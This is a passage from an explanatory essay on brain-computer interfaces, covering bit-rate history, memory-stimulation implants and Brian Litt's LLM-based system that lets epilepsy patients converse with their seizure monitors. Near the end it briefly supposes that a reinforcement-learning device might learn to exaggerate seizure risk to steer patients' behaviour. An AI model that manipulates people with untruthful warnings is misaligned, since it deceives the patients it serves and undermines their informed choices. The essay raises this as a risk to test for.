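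Fifty bits a minute was a reasonable figure for people in 2010. A 2002 review by Jonathan Wolpaw and colleagues had put the best interfaces at 10 to 25 bits a minute. But in 2006 Gopal Santhanam, Krishna Shenoy and others had already reached 6.5 bits a second, or 390 a minute, with implants in monkeys, so it would have been too pessimistic to treat 50 as a natural limit.

Rates have since risen roughly tenfold. In 2024 Neuralink reported 8 bits a second for its first patient, who clicked on squares in a grid with a cursor he moved by thought. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain-computer interface for speech and cursor control* (Card et al., 2025) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that paralyses the muscles, whose implant turned his attempts to speak into text at 56 words a minute. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis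 after paralysis* (Jude et al., 2026), a paralysed user typed 110 characters, or 22 words, a minute by attempting finger movements on an imagined keyboard.

The number of bits in a word depends heavily on how predictable the words are assumed to be. The speech system had a vocabulary of 125,000 words. If every word were equally likely, each would carry $\log_2 125{,}000\approx 17$ bits. But English is so predictable that a reader who knows the preceding text needs only about one bit per character to work out what comes next. At six characters a word, counting the space, that comes to about 6 bits per word.

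| Interface | Reported speed | Bits a second if all choices are equally likely | Bits a second at one bit per character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure from Litt's talk, 2010 | 50 bits a minute | 0.8 | – |
| Neuralink cursor, 2024 | 8 bits a second | 8 | – |
| Attempted speech, 2025 | 56 words a minute | 15.8 | 5.6 |
| Attempted typing, 2026 | 110 characters a minute | 9.0 | 1.8 |

The typing figure assumes 30 keys. The third column is the fairer comparison with 2010 because it counts choices much as the 2010 formula does. It still overstates the speech system's performance, because a language model supplies some of the information by guessing the likely next word. Neuralink's measure penalizes mistakes more heavily than the 2010 formula, since it subtracts wrong clicks from right ones. A user who was right half the time would score zero on Neuralink's measure, but about 1.6 bits per choice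 on the 2010 formula with 36 options.

Some newer numbers don't belong in the table. In 2025 the company Paradromics reported over 200 bits a second from an implant in sheep. It played sounds to the animals and measured how much their brain activity revealed about the sounds. The sheep weren't trying to communicate, so this tests only how much data the hardware can carry.

Interfaces have improved for patients by more than the bit rates show. Card's patient used his system at home for over 3,800 hours in nearly two years and kept a full-time job. Even a very fast interface would be little use for that if it worked only with a researcher in the room.

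These gains only partly support Litt's emphasis on soft electrodes. The speech and typing systems used small, rigid grids of needles, a type that already existed in 2010. They got faster mostly because of better placement in the brain, more electrodes and much better machine learning. Neuralink uses flexible threads with 1,024 electrodes, but many of the threads slipped out of the first patient's brain within weeks, and the company had to change its software to recover the lost speed.

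### Memory and augmentation

Progress on memory has been slower and has gone in a different direction from storing ideas. The most advanced work is at Penn, in the laboratory of the psychologist Michael Kahana, with whom Litt co-wrote a paper on memory and brain rhythms in 2007. Like Litt, Kahana began with epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains. In the late 1990s he visited a children's hospital in Boston that had such patients. According to Penn Today's *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (2026), the staff kept the small part of each recording that they needed for mapping seizures and deleted the rest every night because they had nowhere to store it.

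From recordings like these, Kahana's group learned to predict whether a person would later remember a word, based on brain activity when the person first saw it. In a 2018 experiment, Youssef Ezzyat, Kahana and colleagues used such predictions to control a stimulator in 25 epilepsy patients. When the system predicted that a patient would forget a word, it sent a pulse to the side of the temporal lobe. Patients recalled about 15% more words from the lists with stimulation, or 11 or 12 words instead of 10. The timing and location of stimulation matter a great deal, since two years earlier Joshua Jacobs, Kahana and others had found that directly stimulating the hippocampus and a neighbouring region made memory worse.

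In March 2026 the FDA gave its "Breakthrough" designation to the Smart Neurostimulation System, an implant from this research for adults with memory loss from traumatic brain injury. The designation speeds up review but is not an approval. The device estimates whether the brain is ready to learn and stimulates it when it is not. Even if it succeeds, it won't store or read out memories. Archiving a personality would require knowing what the brain activity means, and Kahana's method works without that knowledge.

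The move from repair to augmentation that Litt expected has not happened with implants either. The patients in these studies had epilepsy, paralysis or a brain injury. A device that helps people with an injured memory may help healthy people less, because Ezzyat's pulses worked by improving memory at moments when it was functioning poorly, and a healthy person may have fewer of those moments.

The bigger obstacle is probably risk. Complications like those in the NeuroVista trial may be acceptable to someone whose seizures no drug can control, but they would be very hard to justify for a student who wants better marks. Methods that need no surgery, like the magnetic pulses Snyder was to discuss, avoid most of this danger, but their effects on healthy people have been small and inconsistent. If augmentation did work, people might also feel pressure to get an implant once their colleagues had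 one.

Litt's call for care in the abstract is consistent with these concerns, but he doesn't indicate which of them he had in mind. He predicted augmentation and urged caution, which is weak evidence that he advocated it. His later work, including his plan for an implant that could exchange messages with the person carrying it, still focused on patients.

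## Devices that talk with their patients

In the abstract of a 2020 NIH grant, *Ghost in the Machine*, Litt called implants "blind to human thoughts, feelings, and behavior". An implant can record brain activity for years without any information about whether the patient slept badly, skipped a pill or had a drink, all of which can bring on a seizure. Litt wrote that sensors elsewhere on the body might help, but suggested it would be easier "if the devices just asked us".

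Neuralink, the NIH and DARPA (the US military's research agency) were spending millions on hardware for brain-computer interfaces, but by Litt's account none of them focused on natural conversation between the device and its owner. The NIH gave him a Pioneer Award to try it. *Brian Litt Receives NIH Pioneer Award to Develop Implantable Neurodevices* (Lerner, 2020) puts the award at $5.6 million over five years. The database lists $1,134,000 for the first year and an end date of August 2025. Pioneer Awards are meant to push scientists in new directions, and Litt wrote that combining machine learning with measurements of human behaviour was new to him.

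### The proposal

In Litt's plan, the implant records brain activity and sends it to computers in the cloud, which have far more computing power than a chip in the skull. A deep neural network, a program that learns patterns from large numbers of examples, analyses the signal there. The network finds its own features in the signal, whereas engineers in Litt's earlier work chose features such as energy and line length by hand.

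A language interface then turns the result into a message to the patient, and turns the patient's reply into data the software can use. The last part is reinforcement learning, in which software tries an action, scores the outcome and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. These actions would include electrical pulses and suggestions about the patient's behaviour.

Reinforcement learning needs frequent scores, and seizures provide them slowly. Suppose a patient averages two seizures a month, and the software tries a new setting for three months. If the setting had no effect, the patient would have six seizures on average, but would have three or fewer about 15% of the time by chance (assuming the seizures are independent of each other). So even if the number of seizures halved, that would be weak evidence that the setting worked, and the software might have dozens of settings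 to try. Patients who can report how they feel several times a day give the software much more to learn from, which is probably the best technical argument for having the device ask them.

When Litt won the award, he gave an example that Penn Medicine (2020) printed. A 30-year-old veteran with a brain injury and an anti-seizure implant is drinking a beer in a bar when the implant texts him to ask what he is doing and warn him that a seizure has become more likely. He explains, and the device stimulates his brain and suggests that he skip the second beer.

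The warning is the hard part of this story, because it has to come before the seizure starts. False alarms are also a bigger problem than in NeuroPace's stimulator, because the patient notices a needless text.

### The system in the hospital

Litt's group first built the part of the system that talks with patients, without the stimulation. Penn Medicine lists the resulting paper as *AI for Real-Time Patient-Brain Communication and Co-Managing Epilepsy*. *Nature Medicine* published it online on 13 October 2026. The first two of its 17 authors are Zack Goldblum and Haoer Shi, doctoral students in Litt's laboratory, and Litt is the senior author. Thirteen adults staying in Penn's epilepsy monitoring unit tried the system over several days.

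The group had shown an earlier version, with seven patients, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. The abstract, *Agentic AI Makes Real-Time Neural Data Conversational for Epilepsy Patients*, describes the system in the most detail. EEG streams from the patient's bedside to a secure cloud service, where programs continuously search it for seizures and spikes between seizures, identify sleep stages, and measure how closely activity in different parts of the brain is synchronized. A large language model, the kind of AI used in chatbots, uses these results to talk with the patient through an app.

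When the software detects a possible seizure, the app sends the patient a message about symptoms. The patient can also start a conversation by typing a question. The language model then works as a ReAct agent, alternating between planning a step and carrying it out. If the patient asks, "Did I have any seizures in my sleep last night?", it might look up when the patient was asleep, request the seizure detections from those hours, and then write the answer. The answer is based on recorded data, so if the detector missed a seizure, the patient will get a fluent but wrong reply.

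The delay from EEG to chat was under three minutes in the 2025 version. That is quick for a hospital, where experts may review recordings only once a day, but most seizures are over before the message arrives. The messages were therefore mostly questions about something that had just happened. Some patients told the researchers they would value warnings before major seizures.

*AI platform lets patients communicate with their medical devices* (2026), Penn's announcement of the study, compares the language model with the technology behind ChatGPT. *Patients Talk Back to Epilepsy Monitors in Real Time* (2026), a Newsroom America article that names the NIH as its source, doesn't identify the language model or the seizure detector. It calls the system a "super intelligence", though it describes ordinary AI.

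The sources also disagree about where the electrodes were. Penn's announcement says they were in the participants' brains, but Yesil (2026), in *AI App Helps Patients Retrain Epilepsy Seizure Detectors*, a physician's summary of the paper, reports that 11 patients had scalp EEG and only two had intracranial EEG. Yesil is probably right, because the numbers are specific and scalp EEG is the usual test in such a unit. If so, the study tested the conversation Litt had proposed, but mostly without implants.

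### What the patients asked and answered

The patients and the system exchanged 1,307 messages, about 100 per patient. Most were about seizures or things that can affect them, such as sleep, mood and energy. The app also sent surveys three times a day. One patient reported that it helped "solidify what I felt to be true" about a link between episodes and emotions. The patient may have discovered a real link, but a few days in hospital is a short time to establish one, and a chatbot that confirms what a patient already believes will seem insightful whether or not the belief is true.

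According to Newsroom America, the system answered over 92% of questions about brain activity with accurate and relevant information. How much the remaining errors matter depends on the question. A muddled chart of last night's sleep does little harm, but a patient wrongly told that the week was free of seizures might decide to drive.

Patients replied to more than 67% of the seizure detections, marking each one true, false or uncertain. The researchers used these replies to fine-tune the detector, training the existing model further on a small number of new examples. Patients often know things that the EEG doesn't show. For instance, brushing one's teeth can produce a rhythm on scalp electrodes that looks rather like a seizure, and the patient can report that they were brushing.

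Newsroom America reported that patient feedback reduced false alarms by about 80%, and that expert feedback "cut alarms by another 2%". The 2% could refer to the original number of false alarms or to those that remained, and either way the experts added very little. But their feedback came second, and if it had come first it might have removed most of the same false alarms.

Fewer false alarms are only an improvement if the detector still catches the real seizures, and the article gives no figure for how many it missed. A detector that never goes off has no false alarms at all. Yesil mentions a gain in precision, the share of alarms that are real, but precision has the same weakness. The example below assumes that the original detector caught ten seizures:

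| Detector | Seizures caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| After, with no seizures lost | 10 | 20 | 33% |
| After, with two seizures lost | 8 | 20 | 29% |

In one of the last two rows, the detector misses a fifth of the seizures it used to catch, although the two rows look almost equally good.

This could easily happen, because people are often unaware of their own seizures, as some diaries in the NeuroVista trial showed. If a patient marks an unnoticed seizure as a false alarm, retraining teaches the detector to ignore similar seizures, which are the ones the patient most needs it to detect. Staff in a monitoring unit can catch the mistake by checking the EEG and video, but at home there would usually be nobody to do so.

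Yesil adds that the improvement came from a "pseudoprospective" simulation, in which researchers replay stored recordings in order and let the detector learn only from the replies it would have had by that point. This is a fairer test than training and scoring a detector on the same data, as Litt's team did in 2001. But it would mean that the patients did not get 80% fewer alerts during their stay.

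### Deciding when to ask an expert

Clinicians could also correct the detector, and Penn's announcement describes an "expert in the loop" algorithm that saves them time by selecting only the most useful recordings for them to review. *Annotating neurophysiologic data at scale with optimized human input* (Xu, Scheid and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is probably related, tested on stored recordings from 28 people with NeuroPace implants and four dogs with NeuroVista implants. Zhongchuan Xu helped lead the work on the chat system, and Litt is the senior author of both papers.

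Xu's team cut the recordings into one-second windows and turned each into a grey image. A neural network first learned to group similar images without any labels from experts. A second, smaller network then learned to tell seizures from other activity, using a few labelled examples. After each round of training, the software chose which recordings to have labelled next. One way to choose is by entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the network gives a probability $p$ that a window shows a seizure, the entropy is

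$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

$H$ falls from 1 at $p=0.5$, where the network's output is no better than a guess, to about 0.08 at $p=0.99$, where the output is nearly certain. The software adds up the scores over neighbouring seconds and sends the most uncertain stretch to an expert, who then doesn't have to label isolated seconds.

The method needed about a sixth as many expert labels as standard methods for similar accuracy. On the dogs' recordings, it scored 0.963, against 0.967 for the winner of an earlier public contest, with 1,050 labelled clips instead of 7,600. It also agreed with experts slightly more than they agreed with each other (0.95 against 0.93, where 1 is perfect), but the margins of error overlap, so this doesn't show that its agreement was better.

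Xu and colleagues acknowledge that when the network assigns high confidence to a wrong answer, the entropy is low and the expert never sees the recording. They suggest adding a statistical check that would flag overconfident answers for review. They also warn that the labels contain errors because experts disagree about what counts as a seizure. Another limitation they acknowledge is that they simulated the whole process on recordings that experts had already labelled. Even so, they conclude that such techniques might "further limit or even replace humans" in some work that requires rigorous review.

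### Taking it home

Several patients asked, unprompted, whether they could take the system home. Goldblum answered, "No, not yet." The group plans large outpatient studies, and Penn's announcement suggests that the system will rarely need clinical supervision as it adapts to each person.

Home will be a harder test, because seizures are rarer there than in a monitoring unit. If a detector raises two false alarms a day, a third of its alarms will be real for a hospital patient who has one seizure a day. For someone at home who has two seizures a month, only about one in 31 will be real, and the false alarms will interrupt daily life. Xu and colleagues also say it is uncertain how well their method would work where seizures are so rare.

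The 2026 study didn't test stimulation either, or whether a device can change what people do. Patients in a monitoring unit don't face everyday choices such as whether to have a second beer. A device that learns which suggestions reduce seizures could be very useful, but it might also learn that exaggerating the risk keeps people out of bars. A trial would have to check whether the messages are truthful as well as count seizures.

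The group's next project, with Penn neurologist Lauren Hammer, may get to stimulation sooner. They are preparing to use the platform to automatically tune deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease. These implants send pulses through wires in the brain, and doctors usually adjust them during clinic visits. Parkinson's suits reinforcement learning better than epilepsy does, because a tremor often responds to a new setting within minutes and the patient can report the change. Litt imagines a device that adjusts itself to how someone feels while walking or writing a letter. He also mentions an insulin pump that could answer questions about a meal. The group is also adding wearable sensors for insomnia and epilepsy.

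### Litt on AI, privacy and control

Litt's public comments on the study are mostly about giving patients information they have been denied. In the Newsroom America article, he says that today's devices are "made first and foremost for doctors", though they collect much that patients would benefit from knowing. He compared the new devices to "your own personal Jiminy Cricket on your shoulder", referring to Pinocchio's conscience. The comparison fits his grant abstract, in which machines "guide us to better choices", but is a little hard to reconcile with the hope of Amy Bany Adams, acting director of NINDS, that the technology "puts patients in the driver's seat". In the bar example, Litt leaves the decision about the second beer to the veteran. He has the device deliver a pulse once the veteran has explained himself, and doesn't mention whether the veteran could refuse it.

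In *AI & Clinical Neuroscience*, an undated set of slides, Litt sketched a morning in a clinic in 2035. At eight, he sees a patient whom a computer has referred because it predicts a disease that hasn't appeared yet. At nine, he plans another patient's surgery by comparing the case with many earlier ones. At ten, a patient whose disease has resisted treatment gets a device that learns and teaches. At eleven, the clinic uploads the morning's data and retrains its models.

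The barriers to this that Litt listed included privacy, security, "piracy", and data that companies and hospitals keep to themselves. Conversation makes the privacy problem worse, since a record of someone's drinking, moods and missed pills would interest an insurer more than raw EEG would. The chat system used a cloud service that complies with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, but Litt wanted the laws modernised. He also proposed legal standards for sharing data and new forms of ownership for medical records. He has a commercial stake in the outcome, since he disclosed on the same slides that he had co-founded four companies, including Hyperfine, which makes portable MRI scanners.

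Another barrier on the list is 'AI "risks" – Asimov's 3 laws'. In Isaac Asimov's stories, a robot must not harm people or let them come to harm, must obey orders unless that would cause harm, and must protect itself if the first two laws allow. Litt put "risks" in quotation marks and added no detail, so he may have been dismissing the worry or abbreviating it.

At a 2024 workshop on AI and neuroscience, Litt was among the speakers who wanted funders to support shared, lasting systems for research data, according to the National Academies' *Exploring Future Opportunities for Continued Collaboration* (2024). Sejnowski, who had also spoken at the 2010 Summit, raised existential threats from AI in the closing discussion. The published account has no remarks from Litt on that subject, only from Sejnowski and another speaker, Hill.
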